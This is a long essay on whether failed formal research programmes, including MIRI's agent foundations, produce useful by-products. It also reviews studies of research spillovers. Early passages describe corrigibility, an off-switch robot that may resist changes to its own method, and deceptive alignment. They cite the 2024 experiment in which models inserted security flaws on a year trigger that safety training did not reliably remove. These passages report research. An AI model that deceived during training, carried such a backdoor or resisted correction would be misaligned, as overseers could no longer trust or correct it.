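Corrigibility is one example of a formalization that failed at its main aim but was useful indirectly. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley cited MIRI's work on it in a paper about a robot with an off switch. Suppose the robot thinks an action is equally likely to gain its owner £60 or cost her £40. If it simply acts, the average gain is £10. If it lets her decide and she knows which outcome to expect, she allows only the profitable action, and the average gain is £30. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. Soares and Fallenstein had already raised a difficulty with this kind of solution in 2014.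 A machine that is uncertain about human values may accept correction on the points it is uncertain about, but it will resist changes to how it handles that uncertainty, even if its method is faulty.

Another concept is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue different goals later. Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others introduced the term in 2019, when Hubinger was connected with MIRI. In January 2024 Hubinger and his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that they had trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The experiment used no theorem from agent foundations, but it tested a worry that Hubinger had helped to state precisely, so it clearly counts as a use of the concept.

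Stuart Armstrong, a research associate of MIRI based in Oxford, worked with three researchers at DeepMind on agents that learn what people want while they act. According to MIRI, they showed how such an agent can manipulate the learning process and under what conditions it can't. The work addressed the agenda's questions about values and directly involved a leading AI company.

It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway. People who trained neural networks would sooner or later have noticed models that behave differently when their inputs suggest nobody is checking. But they might not have looked for this behavior before it appeared, and the concept probably helped most by prompting them to look early. The effect on people's careers is even harder to judge. Christiano, who co-wrote the 2014 cooperation result, was appointed head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute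 in 2024. He had written a technical report for MIRI, but he was also a theoretical computer scientist at Berkeley, and most of his later work on alignment took a different approach.

#### Hopes and claims

Other payoffs are still only hoped for. Soares and Fallenstein expected that an ideal theory of reasoning would help people design and evaluate practical systems, even if nobody could run the ideal. None of the uses described above involves running a logical inductor or checking a trained model against the logical induction criterion. Infra-Bayesianism is supposed to bring the mathematics of machine learning to problems about agents that are part of their world, and Kosoy's group is still working on this.

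Some people close to the programme rate its influence more highly. In a discussion of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), one employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI, but stressed that this was a personal opinion. That opinion is plausible for the team's vocabulary, since terms such as corrigibility have spread well beyond MIRI, but it is not evidence that the theorems have had a similar effect.

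### Abandoned at MIRI, unfinished elsewhere

Nobody has proved that the main aim, a useful theory of reliable reasoning, is impossible. Such a proof would be hard to find because the agenda never defined exactly what the theory had to achieve. Researchers have refuted some narrower hopes. Löb's theorem rules out the simplest way for a system to trust a successor, and Hutter's proposal for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements failed because no computer can approximate it.

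MIRI has abandoned the main aim of this research, and other people are still pursuing it with less money. The question of uncertainty about mathematics now has a partial answer, which it lacked in 2013. There is still no generally accepted theory of what would follow if a program did something it will not in fact do, or of agents that are part of their world.

Unlike Carnap or Hilbert, though, Soares and Fallenstein set themselves a deadline: their theory was supposed to be ready before smarter-than-human AI. Developers have since made AI far more capable by training better neural networks, without waiting for the theory. If that continues, the agenda could produce everything Soares and Fallenstein wanted, but too late to achieve its aim.

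## How typical these cases are

The older programmes are a biased sample, because failed formalizations tend to be remembered only if they led to something useful. Students still hear about Hilbert's decision problem largely because it led to the Turing machine. Few people could name a formalization that failed in 1930 and led to nothing, since textbooks don't cover them. Agent foundations is less subject to this bias because it is recent enough that people would know about it whether or not anything had come of it.

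Suppose 200 ambitious formalizations failed in the twentieth century, and ten of them led to something widely used. Historians remember those ten, along with ten of the other 190 that are known for unrelated reasons, such as a famous founder or an enormous budget. Anyone who studied the remembered cases would find a large payoff in half of them, although the true rate was one in twenty. Studying more of the remembered cases would not correct the estimate, since they all come from the same group of twenty.

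There is also a bias in the other direction. Historians have argued for decades about whether von Neumann took ideas from Turing, but nobody studies a programme this closely when it seems to have produced nothing. Some of these programmes may therefore have had by-products that nobody has looked for.

### Woodger's axioms for biology

Joseph Henry Woodger's attempt to put biology into symbolic logic is a standard example of an unproductive formalization. Woodger (1894–1981) was a London embryologist who came to believe that biologists argued fruitlessly because their terms lacked clear meanings. He taught himself logic from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and Tarski became his mentor. In *The Axiomatic Method in Biology* (1937), he offered biologists an exact language with which, he wrote, "we need not dispute, we need only calculate and experiment".

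The system has ten undefined terms. P means "is part of", T means "is before in time", and U links a cell to the cells that come from it by division or fusion. The others stand for organized unities, cells, whole organisms, male gametes, female gametes, environments and genetic properties. One of the simplest axioms is about P. In modern notation it is

∀x ∀y ∀z (P(x, y) ∧ P(y, z) → P(x, z))

If x is part of y and y is part of z, then x is part of z. For example, a nucleus is part of a cell and the cell is part of an embryo, so the nucleus is part of the embryo.

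Other notions can be defined by combining the terms. For example, we could define a fertilized egg as a cell that comes from a male gamete and a female gamete:

Zygote(z) ↔ Cell(z) ∧ ∃x ∃y (Male(x) ∧ Female(y) ∧ U(x, z) ∧ U(y, z))

Woodger redefined a number of notions from genetics, embryology and taxonomy in this style, and derived some of the basic relations between them.

Biologists already knew what a fertilized egg was, and the formula did not help them learn anything more about it. Evolving Thoughts' *The ontology of biology 2* (2008) remarks that it was unclear how the system helped theories in biology, and that even logicians found it difficult. Woodger had promised in his preface that readers would need only time, patience, pencil and paper. But an admiring reviewer, who compared the book to William Harvey's work on the circulation of the blood, predicted that it would terrify biologists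 and that most of them would not read it.

Reviewing the book in *Nature*, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane instead criticized some of the biological assumptions behind the axioms, which exact notation does not correct. The encyclopedia entry *Woodger, Joseph Henry (1894–1981)* suggests that it may have been too early to axiomatize biology, or that it may not be possible to axiomatize biology fully. The timing was certainly bad, because nobody in 1937 knew what genes were made of, so the terms that Woodger was trying to define exactly were about to change.

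Woodger published a simpler version in 1939 and two more explanations in 1940. He also spent time at Yale helping the psychologist Clark Hull put a theory of rote learning into axioms. He eventually asked Hull to take his name off the book and told him that the visit had been a complete failure. In 1975 the philosopher Michael Ruse called Woodger's work a "biological dead-end".

In *Rethinking Woodger's Legacy in the Philosophy of Biology* (2014), Nicholson and Gawne reply that critics have read only a small part of what Woodger wrote. Their best evidence is a 1945 paper on comparing the anatomy of different animals. A human arm and a bat's wing look very different, but each has one long bone next to the shoulder, then two side by side, then a cluster of small ones. Woodger matched bones by their positions relative to other bones, using three relations, including "is articulated with", and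 ignored their shape and size. If the bones of two animals match in this way, the animals share what he called a *Bauplan*. He introduced this German word to English-speaking biologists, who still use it.

Nicholson and Gawne also point to Woodger's influence on the classification of species. The biologist John Gregg based a 1954 book on Woodger's account of how groups nest inside larger groups. Willi Hennig, who founded the now standard practice of classifying species by common descent, wrote in 1966 that Woodger's and Gregg's work was extraordinarily important because it clarified the nature of such hierarchies. Nicholson and Gawne say Woodger also inspired a more recent group of researchers, who have been developing a formal language for molecular biology, partly to aid data mining.

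This legacy is real, but little of it comes from the 1937 book. Nicholson and Gawne concede that the book did not bring about the revolution Woodger hoped for, "and probably for good reason". They put most weight on *Biological Principles* (1929), which he wrote before he turned to symbolic logic. The paper on anatomy does use formal methods, so his formal work as a whole had at least one by-product. But it probably made little difference, since the word *Bauplan* already existed in German, and Hennig published his first book on classification in 1950, before Gregg's book and the work by Woodger that Gregg relied on.

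Even the standard example of a barren programme had a by-product. Historians who searched fifty years of any energetic scholar's publications would probably find a term that caught on or a grateful famous reader. If that is enough to count, nearly every programme has a by-product and the rate is not very informative. To get a useful rate, researchers have to choose the sample and decide what counts before looking at the results.

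### Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s, American officials tried to measure more systematically how much undirected research had contributed to practical technology. Undirected research is done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

The Department of Defense ran a study called Project Hindsight, led by Chalmers Sherwin and Colonel Raymond Isenson. Its teams compared recent weapons systems with the systems they had replaced, and looked for the advances that made the new ones better. They found 710 of these advances, which they called events, and classed 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only 0.3 per cent, or about two events, came from undirected science.

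Many scientists were furious, as the Physics Today headline *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* suggests. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much undirected research, then sponsored its own study, TRACES. Its researchers traced the history of the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory) and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique. According to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), they classed about 70 per cent of the events they found as non-mission research, a category similar to Hindsight's undirected research.

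Much of the difference comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight counted only work done since the Second World War, a window of about twenty years. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. The article gives figures from TRACES for how much of each kind of research was already complete at various times before an innovation appeared:

| Years before the innovation | Non-mission research completed | Mission-oriented research completed |
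|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

We can use these figures to estimate what TRACES would have found with Hindsight's window. Of every 100 events, 70 are non-mission research, and a twenty-year window keeps 21 of those. If the other 30 all followed the mission-oriented pattern, the window would keep about 19 of them, and the non-mission share would fall from 70 per cent to about 53. Some of the 30 were development work, which probably came later, so the window may have kept more of them. If it kept all 30, the share would be 41 per cent.

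Even after this large drop, 41 per cent is far above 0.3, so there must be other reasons for the difference. Hindsight counted only what had changed between an old system and its replacement, so if both had radar, the physics behind radar was left out. The two studies also chose different sorts of technology. Hindsight's missiles and aircraft were well established, while the video recorder in TRACES was new and probably closer to its scientific origins. For this reason, the article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine concludes that TRACES does not refute Hindsight.

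Counting events also treats them as equally important. The transistor, one of Hindsight's few events from basic science, changed how engineers could build almost every later weapon, but it counted as much as a minor improvement in a manufacturing technique. Hindsight's report acknowledged that the events were not of equal value, but the percentages don't reflect this.

Sherwin and Isenson wrote that their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over fifty years or more. Their finding and that of TRACES could both be roughly right, since undirected research may contribute little that is new to the next model of a missile but a great deal to inventions that appear decades later. A study that looked back only as far as Hindsight did would also have missed how Hilbert's programme slowly led to the theory of computation.

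Neither study shows how often undirected research proves useful, though. Both started from finished products and traced the research behind them, so neither covered research that no product had used. Even if 70 per cent of the research behind the video recorder was undirected, 99 per cent of undirected research could still have led to nothing.

### Following health grants forward

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) started instead from 153,076 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2005, including those that came to nothing. They found the papers that acknowledged each grant, then looked for patents up to 2012 that cited those papers.

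By this measure, 43 per cent of the grants had produced research cited in a patent. Payoffs that mattered to patients were much rarer, with fewer than 5 per cent of grants producing research cited in a patent for an approved drug, even after twenty years. The share of grants with research cited in any patent also varied by subject. After about fifteen years, it was over 60 per cent for grants from the institute for allergy and infectious diseases and about 20 per cent for those from the institute for mental health.

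A citation does not show that the patent depended on the grant. A company might have done the research itself, or the NIH might have funded subjects that were about to take off anyway. Azoulay and colleagues addressed this by using a quirk in how the NIH awards grants. Committees of scientists rank the applications in their own subject. Each institute then combines the rankings for its disease and funds applications in order until the money runs out. Near the cut-off, funding depends largely on luck. Suppose two areas of cancer research each have five equally good applications near the cut-off, and the institute funds two from one area and three from the other. The second area then has an extra grant by chance. The researchers compared many such areas to estimate what the extra money achieved.

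An extra $10 million for a research area leads to an estimated 2.7 more patents by private companies. This is close to a direct measurement of counterfactual credit, because it covers all patents in related areas and so allows for research that companies would otherwise have done themselves. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.4, so the true number could plausibly be close to zero or above five.

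Many of the extra patents were for other diseases. The same $10 million led to an estimated 1.4 patents in the disease area that the grant came from and 2.2 in other areas. These add up to more than the overall estimate of 2.7, so they are more useful for comparing the two groups than as separate totals. A simpler analysis, which relies on statistical controls rather than luck near the cut-off, gives 2.7 in the same area and 2.3 in others. It seems safest to say that about half of the benefit went to other diseases.

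That does not mean that half of it was unplanned. The NIH is divided into institutes for particular diseases or parts of the body, and much of the research they fund is relevant to several of them. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of the National Cancer Institute paying for a study of cell division in frog embryos, which might also help people who work on ageing or tissue regeneration. A biologist could have predicted that when the grant was awarded, so such a result might not be a by-product by the definition used for the five programmes.

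Aiming at a disease made surprisingly little difference to whether a project led to patents. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), a news report on related work by Azoulay and others, states that about 35 per cent of disease-oriented grants led to patents, compared with 30 per cent of the rest.

Coburn, Yaqub and colleagues used papers instead of patents in *Cross-disease spillover from research funding*. They mapped 337,573 publications from a sample of grants for four diseases and found that spillovers between diseases varied in frequency and direction. A figure of about one half is therefore an average for the NIH and is unlikely to hold for every disease.

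### Energy grants

Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied grants from the US Department of Energy to small firms. Some states add their own money when a local firm wins one of these grants, so firms in different states can receive different amounts for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their ideas. Myers and Lanahan used these differences to estimate the effect of the money.

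They also avoided relying on citations, because an engineer may learn something from a competitor's product or a former colleague without citing anything. They used the wording of the grants to work out which patent classes each grant was relevant to, and then measured how patenting changed in those and related classes, whoever owned the patents.

For every patent the grant-funded firms produced, spillovers led others to produce three more. About 60 per cent of the spillovers were in the United States, and many were in technologies quite different from the ones the grants were for. The National Academies report, from this research, that an additional patent costs three to four times as much grant money if we count only patents that fit the grant's objective. This would mean that roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the additional patents did not fit it.

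This is the strongest evidence so far that research money often has its effects outside the area the funder targeted. *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2026, still uses the same estimate of three patents for each one. But the grants went to small companies that were developing products, and that work is very different from mathematical logic.

Research closer to science may spread more widely. Dyevre (2024) found that patents from publicly funded research were more than twice as likely as those from private research to rely on scientific publications, even after allowing for differences in what went into the research. The publicly funded patents were also cited in a wider range of patent classes and more often opened up new fields. It would be encouraging for theorists if this pattern extended to pure theory, but patent data can't be used to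 show that it does.

### From patents to formal theory

The grant studies support the conclusion that benefits outside the intended area, like those of the five programmes, are common in ordinary funded research and not limited to the famous cases that historians choose. It is much harder to estimate from these studies how often failed formalizations produce such benefits.

Patents are a poor way to look for the by-products of theory. American law does not allow patents on mathematical formulas or abstract ideas. Nobody holds a patent on the Turing machine, exchangeability or stable models, and Guha's web vocabularies were free for anyone to use. Someone who counted only patents might well have concluded that most of the five programmes had produced nothing. Some companies hold patents on software that uses these ideas, but a patent for a scheduling program is unlikely to cite a 1980 paper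 on default reasoning.

The grant studies also don't record whether each project met its own aim. A cancer project that helped with diabetes counts the same whether or not it made progress on cancer. For failed formalizations we would need the rate among the failures alone. Suppose half of the NIH grants met their own goals. The overall figure of 43 per cent could then mean that successes and failures each led to a cited paper 43 per cent of the time, or that 70 per cent of the successes and only 16 per cent of the failures did. The second seems more likely, since a project that works usually gives other people more to use, but we can't tell from the published figures. Theory might also be an exception. Gödel's theorem was useful to other people because it showed that something could not be done, and it is hard to think of many failed drug studies that were useful for that reason.

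Then there is the difference in scale. The average NIH grant in the sample was worth about $1.6 million. A programme such as Cyc or nonmonotonic logic consists of many projects over several decades, so it has many more chances to produce something. If each project has only a 5 per cent chance of a notable by-product, and the chances are independent, then a programme with 50 projects has a chance of

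1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

of producing at least one. It would therefore be surprising if a large programme left nothing at all. We learn more by asking how valuable its by-products were for the effort spent on them, and the NIH figures suggest that most of the value comes from a few rare cases.

Finally, the rates for infectious diseases and mental health differ threefold, even though the two institutes belong to the same agency, have similar rules and were measured in the same way. That is a reason not to expect a rate from either institute, or from any other field, to hold for logic.

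A reasonable guess is that large formal programmes usually leave something useful behind, but very rarely anything on the scale of the theory of computation. Nobody knows how rarely. Researchers could find out with existing methods, starting from a list made before the results were known, such as every formal system that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* reviewed in 1938, which included Woodger's book. For each system, they would record what its author promised, whether it worked, and what anyone outside the field had done with it fifty years later. Nobody seems to have tried this. The list would leave out programmes that never produced a book or a paper, but it would include many that have since been forgotten.

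## What the cases share and where they differ

People remember these five programmes partly because something came of them, so the cases can't show what makes a payoff likely. But one programme that produced a payoff without meeting a supposed requirement is enough to rule that requirement out.

The estimates of counterfactual credit in the table are rough judgements.

| Programme | Main aim | How it ended | What it passed on | Kind of by-product | Lag | Counterfactual credit |
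|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonmonotonic logic | A program with common sense | Fast reasoning refuted, general common sense abandoned, theory of defaults unfinished | Stable models and ASP | Tool | 18 years (1980–1998) | Moderate for the language, low for the solvers |
| Carnap's inductive logic | One logical measure of evidence | Abandoned in stages; a universal computable method refuted | A central question for Solomonoff, exact problems for philosophers | Concept | 22 years (1942–1964) | Low for Bayesian epistemology, moderate for Solomonoff's method |
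| Cyc | Enough common sense for a machine to learn by reading | Unfinished | Guha's training, which he used in web formats and vocabularies | Trained person | 15 years (1984–1999) | Low to moderate |
| Hilbert's programme | A finitary consistency proof and a decision procedure | Refuted | An exact definition of a procedure | Theorem and concept | About 35 years (1921 to the mid-1950s) | Fairly high for the theory of computation, low for hardware |
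| Agent foundations | A theory of reliable reasoning, in time for advanced AI | Abandoned at MIRI, unfinished elsewhere | Corrigibility, deceptive alignment, ideas in game theory | Concepts and theorems | 4 years (2013–2017) | Low for game theory, unclear for the concepts |

The lags depend heavily on what counts as the first use. Cyc's would be 27 years if we counted schema.org as its first. The lag for agent foundations is short partly because the Berkeley researchers who took up corrigibility in 2017 already worked on AI safety. Agent foundations is now about thirteen years old, and at that age none of the other four programmes had reached the first use listed here. This is weak evidence that more will come of agent foundations, since the table includes only older programmes that eventually produced something useful.

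### Four possible requirements

Perhaps people can reuse a formal object only if it is exact enough to make sense without its original aim. Stable models fit this well, because the 1988 definition can be understood without any theory of belief. Turing's machines and Carnap's formulas also fit. Agent foundations fits worst, because its most widely used idea is probably corrigibility, which Soares and Fallenstein admitted nobody had defined exactly, while logical induction has an exact definition and far fewer users. Exactness isn't enough either. Cyc's assertions were exact, but hardly anyone outside the company used them, and biologists didn't take up Woodger's axioms.

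An indirect payoff may also require someone outside the programme to have a problem that the formal object fits. Solomonoff had wanted a general method of discovery since his teens. The search engines had a confusing set of vocabularies, and computer scientists in the 1950s needed a theory of their own. Researchers at Berkeley wanted to know when a robot would let its owner switch it off. Nonmonotonic logic fits this pattern least well. Many people had search problems, but they already had other tools, and none was asking for stable models. The Kentucky and Helsinki groups built their software with no application in mind and borrowed graph problems to test it.

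Even so, the lack of an outside problem explains some disappointments well. Guha and colleagues admit that they sometimes got carried away and added terms to schema.org that hardly anyone used. They later removed some of these, which so far they have had to do only with large vocabularies that lacked a strong application. The successful terms are a useful comparison because the same people designed them, published them in the same place and had the support of the same search engines.

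Open publication makes an idea easier to pick up, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to want it. Four of the programmes published their main results, and Cyc is the exception. Its designers described their methods in articles, but the company licensed the full system and gave away only smaller versions. According to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp*, Lenat hoped that hobbyists would add terms and help make Cyc the standard knowledge base for AI. Few people used the free versions, and Cyc's most valuable by-product left the project when Guha changed jobs.

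The last candidate is that users must cut the formalism to a small part that a computer can handle. Nonmonotonic logic fits this best. Marek and colleagues explain that ASP took its basic language from Datalog, the database rule language, which has no function symbols. A function symbol such as "the successor of" lets a program build endless names (0, the successor of 0, the successor of that, and so on). Without such symbols, a program with finitely many names has finitely many copies of each rule, so the grounder can finish. With both function symbols and "not", logic programs can define things that no computer can compute.

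Schema.org also started small, but within four years it had more than twice as many classes and about five times as many relations. Guha and colleagues say they usually begin with something simple enough for webmasters, and add detail once people use it and ask for more. Starting simple and adding detail on request may matter more than the vocabulary's final size.

Hilbert's programme meets this requirement only in part. SAT solvers decide a small part of logic, but Turing's machine was valuable because it was completely general. Carnap's inductive logic fits worst. His rule for predicting the next ball takes a few seconds to apply with pencil and paper, and Solomonoff replaced it with a method that no computer can carry out. Statisticians use a small, tractable piece of the same mathematics, the Dirichlet prior, but they probably got little of it from Carnap.

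On a strict reading, none of the four is necessary. An outside problem still looks like the most important, since exact and freely available work often went unused without one.

### Why people reuse mathematical forms

Scientists often use equations from other fields, including equations that did exactly what their inventors wanted. Philosophers who study this practice usually start from Paul Humphreys's idea of a computational template, a mathematical form or method that people can use in many subjects because it is general and they can calculate with it. Knuuttila and Loettgers (2023), in *Model templates*, point out that a template may be general long before people can calculate with it. The Lotka–Volterra equations, for example, date from the 1920s, but scientists could make full use of them only once they had computers.

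The equations describe predators and prey. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then

dx/dt = (a − by)x

dy/dt = (ex − c)y

where a, b, c and e are positive constants. Left alone, the prey multiply at rate a and the predators die off at rate c. Each predator lowers the growth rate of the prey, and each prey animal raises that of the predators. The two populations rise and fall in turn.

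In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin modeled booms and slumps with equations of the same form as Volterra's predator-prey equations. Employment takes the place of the prey, and wages' share of national income takes the place of the predator. High employment strengthens workers' bargaining power, so wages take a larger share. That cuts profits and investment, and employment falls. Humphreys (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, grants that Goodwin saw an analogy with Volterra's work, but stresses that he derived his equations from economic assumptions. Anyone can check those assumptions without knowing the biology.

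In Humphreys's view, a purely mathematical template gets all its empirical content from the mapping, which specifies what each symbol stands for. For example, the same growing network can represent journal articles that cite each other or people who meet during a day.

A formalization can fail at its main aim because its symbols do not fit what they were supposed to describe, yet still be useful because they fit something else. The rules "a if not b; b if not a" are a poor account of what to believe, but the same rules, interpreted differently, are a good account of a choice between two components.

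Scientists can also apply a template where it doesn't fit. In one popular model of growing networks, the chance that a new point links to an existing point is proportional to the number of links the existing point already has. Humphreys reports that Sidney Redner tested this assumption on more than a million citations in the journal *Physical Review* and confirmed it for papers with up to a hundred citations. In many other applications, scientists never test the assumption. They find the pattern of links that the model predicts, but other processes can also produce that pattern. A count of the fields that use a template can therefore overstate how much good it has done.

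#### The ideas that come with the mathematics

Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers think Humphreys leaves out why anyone would try a particular template in a new field. Knuuttila and Loettgers, in *Magnetized Memories*, discuss a model of magnets that became a model of memory. In Ernst Ising's 1925 model, each of many tiny magnets has a spin S of +1 or −1, and its neighbours push it one way or the other. The total push on magnet i is

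hᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ Sⱼ

where Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between magnets i and j. David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick later adapted the model to disordered magnets, in which some links favour the same direction and others favour opposite directions.

In 1982 John Hopfield used very similar mathematics for a network of simplified nerve cells. Suppose three cells must store the pattern +1, +1, −1. We set the link between the first two cells to +1 because they agree, and their links to the third to −1 because it differs. If the network starts with the damaged pattern −1, +1, −1, the total input to the first cell is (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2. Because this is positive, the cell switches to +1, which restores the stored pattern.

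Researchers took over both a general equation they could calculate with and the idea of cooperative phenomena, in which many small interactions produce an orderly pattern in the whole. The equation alone was not enough to suggest where else to use it. Knuuttila and Loettgers therefore use the term "model template" for a mathematical structure together with the general idea that suggests where to try it.

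Answer set programming (ASP) supports each side on a different point. The original idea of rival belief sets helped researchers find the template, but people who use ASP to plan a work schedule don't need that idea. Corrigibility fits neither account well, because researchers took the general idea and built their own mathematics for it.

#### What these accounts leave out

The field that receives a template also has its own habits and standards. In *Model Transfer in Science*, a survey of this literature, Herfeld notes that economists have been readier to accept outside models compatible with their idea of equilibrium. Prolog programmers and database researchers were similarly slow to accept programs with several models, because they were used to wanting a single answer.

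Accounts based on templates can explain why an idea was reusable, but they also tend to leave out the person who reused it. This matters most for Cyc. The idea of describing things by labelled links was available to everyone in the 1970s, but it took somebody who knew both knowledge bases and browsers, in this case Guha, to put it into a web format.

Some results can be reused along with the template. Lin's *Knowledge Transfer, Templates, and the Spillovers* starts with a case where only the template was reused. In the 1950s Noam Chomsky used the step-by-step derivations of mathematical logic to generate sentences, but he didn't need any of logic's conclusions about truth or valid reasoning. "They are flying planes" has two derivations, one in which "are flying" is the verb and one in which "flying planes" is a noun phrase. Logicians rarely care which of two proofs leads to a theorem, but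 for Chomsky the two derivations explained why the sentence has two meanings.

Lin uses "spillover" for the opposite case, in which a claim in one field can only be justified by a claim established earlier in another field with the same formal framework. By this definition, the halting problem seems to have been a spillover when researchers used it to understand the limits of automatic programming, because they not only reused Turing's machines but also relied on what logicians had already proved about them. Such by-products are especially valuable because the new users don't have to repeat the hardest work.

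Herfeld also observes that philosophers have mostly studied successful transfers, so this literature has the same bias as the five cases. It helps more with explaining how a transfer worked than with predicting whether one will. *Model Transfer as a Case of Interdisciplinary Research in Science* (Herfeld and Peruzzi, 2026) begins to classify the changes people make to a model so that it works in a new field. A similar list of models that nobody managed to adapt would be very useful here.

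### Using a formalism and rejecting it

Templates can't explain the cases where people benefited, or say they did, from rejecting a formalism. Schema.org's designers avoided Cyc's large hierarchy of concepts, and Hillis rejected what he saw as Cyc's requirement for consistency. Caspar Oesterheld replaced programs that search for proofs with one that usually just simulates its opponent.

A failed programme is usually harder to credit when someone rejects its formalism than when someone reuses it, because reuse tends to leave evidence, such as a definition, some notation or a citation. Someone who rejects a formalism may leave only a recollection, and might have reached the same view without the failure, as Hillis says he did.

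Unlike some other payoffs, a proof that a formalism can't do its job seems to require an exact claim or question. Putnam could not have refuted a vague suggestion that evidence supports hypotheses to some degree, and Church and Turing needed an exact question from Hilbert and Ackermann.

Turing's machines belong partly in both groups. He invented them to show that the procedure Hilbert wanted does not exist, and other people then used them for other purposes.

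### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

The record is a poor guide for a funder who wants to know what a stalled programme might still lead to before deciding whether to continue it.

In nonmonotonic logic, the clearest early statement pointed the wrong way, since Reiter had dismissed theories like "a if not b; b if not a" as unacceptable. Marek and colleagues recall that around 1990 people increasingly felt the logics might be little more than a theoretical exercise. Marek and Truszczyński published their proof about kernels in 1991, and it already contained a way to turn search problems into logic programs. Yet when they started DeReS the next year, they expected its users to be AI researchers who wanted default reasoning. They say that by 1996, when they presented DeReS at a conference, they knew they were close to a new way of solving problems. The payoff was therefore in print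 for about five years before the people who had written it down recognized it. (This is their own later account, and they may have placed the moment of recognition too early or too late.)

Lenat came closer to a correct forecast with Cyc. In a 1990 midterm report, he and Guha argued that the project might conclude within the next five years and described how. It did not. In 1995, after Guha had left, Lenat suggested that Cyc could supply the standard ontology of the web. The web did need a shared vocabulary, but it came from elsewhere.

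Carnap could have foreseen the most original use of his work, since he made notes about Solomonoff in 1951, but there is no sign that he expected anything like Solomonoff's 1964 theory. Even von Neumann, who understood both the logic and the engineering, doubted in 1945 that the universal machine, which came out of Hilbert's programme, was much of a guide to building real machines. He was probably right about design, but the idea turned out to be useful mainly in teaching and theory.

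Soares and Fallenstein predicted in 2014 that agent foundations would have practical benefits. They expected the benefits to come from the theory, but so far people have made more use of the concepts. Several of these uses were already visible by the time MIRI turned away from the research in 2024, so naming them then took little foresight.

Those who did make forecasts mostly expected others to use the formalism for something close to the original aim. It would have been more promising to look for outsiders whose problems had the same structure, whatever the symbols originally meant. In 1991 this might have revealed the use of stable models, because the kernel problem was already known to be equivalent in difficulty to many practical problems. It would not have helped with Hilbert's programme in 1931, because there were no computer scientists yet.

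## Whether to judge formal alignment work by its goal or its by-products

Agent foundations has supplied concepts more than usable theory. Whether that means it has done badly or reasonably well depends on what the work was for, and its supporters have never agreed about that.

### Four arguments for the work

Rice and Manheim sorted what supporters had said into four arguments. Each requires the research to produce something different.

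| Argument | What the research has to produce | How important that would make it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that is useful for AI safety | Worth doing |
| Deconfusion | A clearer understanding of agency, with or without an exact theory | Essential |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe advanced AI from the ground up | Essential |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly how any AI will behave | Essential |

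Wei Dai, an independent researcher on decision theory, has used the first argument. He thinks work on decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed way of making decisions could go wrong, but he doesn't claim it is more useful than other research. People who use the second argument make a much stronger claim, comparing aligning an AI today to sending a rocket to the Moon before anyone had invented calculus.

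The last two arguments differ in how many kinds of advanced AI the theory must cover. For precise specification, it needs to cover only one kind, which engineers can then build, while for prediction it has to cover whatever engineers happen to build, including neural networks whose internal workings nobody understands.

The paper grew out of a forum post by riceissa (2020), *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*. HRAD, or highly reliable agent designs, is another name for agent foundations. Several researchers replied that prediction was too much to hope for. Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that anyone could have such a theory while advanced AI was still new. Vanessa Kosoy pointed to Rice's theorem (named after a different Rice), a generalization of the halting problem that rules out any general method for predicting what arbitrary programs will do. But John Wentworth, another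 alignment researcher, replied that he was mainly working towards this and expected to be able to solve it.

Of the four arguments, only incidental utility depends on by-products. The other three concern the main aim, though deconfusion can be hard to classify. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that most of the benefit would come from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they are open. A funder might regard a clearly stated problem as a by-product, but for Yudkowsky it was a large part of the research's purpose. If a funder and researchers don't settle this beforehand, they can look at the same result and disagree about whether the project worked.

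Incidental utility is also the only one of the four that can't rank agent foundations above other research. If a funder has £1 million and five proposals that each need all of it, all five would probably produce useful by-products, so all five pass.

### Judging by the goal

A funder who wants to reduce the risk from AI has good reasons to ignore many by-products. Some will come too late. Stable models took eighteen years to reach people who configure products, but those people had no deadline. Others will come in time but have little to do with the risk. Caspar Oesterheld's program that cooperates with a copy of itself is a neat result, but anyone who mainly wanted better game theory could have paid game theorists to work on it.

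By-products can also excuse any failure, since every large programme produces some. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who called Carnap's programme degenerating, distinguished healthy research programmes from those that survive on excuses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he thought every programme has a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up, and a belt of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. Changing these assumptions is not wrong in itself. When a planet strays from its predicted orbit, a follower of Newton can reasonably look for another planet pulling on it.

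For Lakatos, a programme is progressive if its new theories predict surprising things and some of the predictions come true. His examples include the return of Halley's comet and Einstein's prediction that two stars would appear to be a different distance apart during an eclipse than at night. A degenerating programme predicts nothing new, or its predictions keep failing and its members explain the failures afterwards. Lakatos put Marxism in this group because Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution to come in the most industrialized society, and explained only afterwards why it came in Russia.

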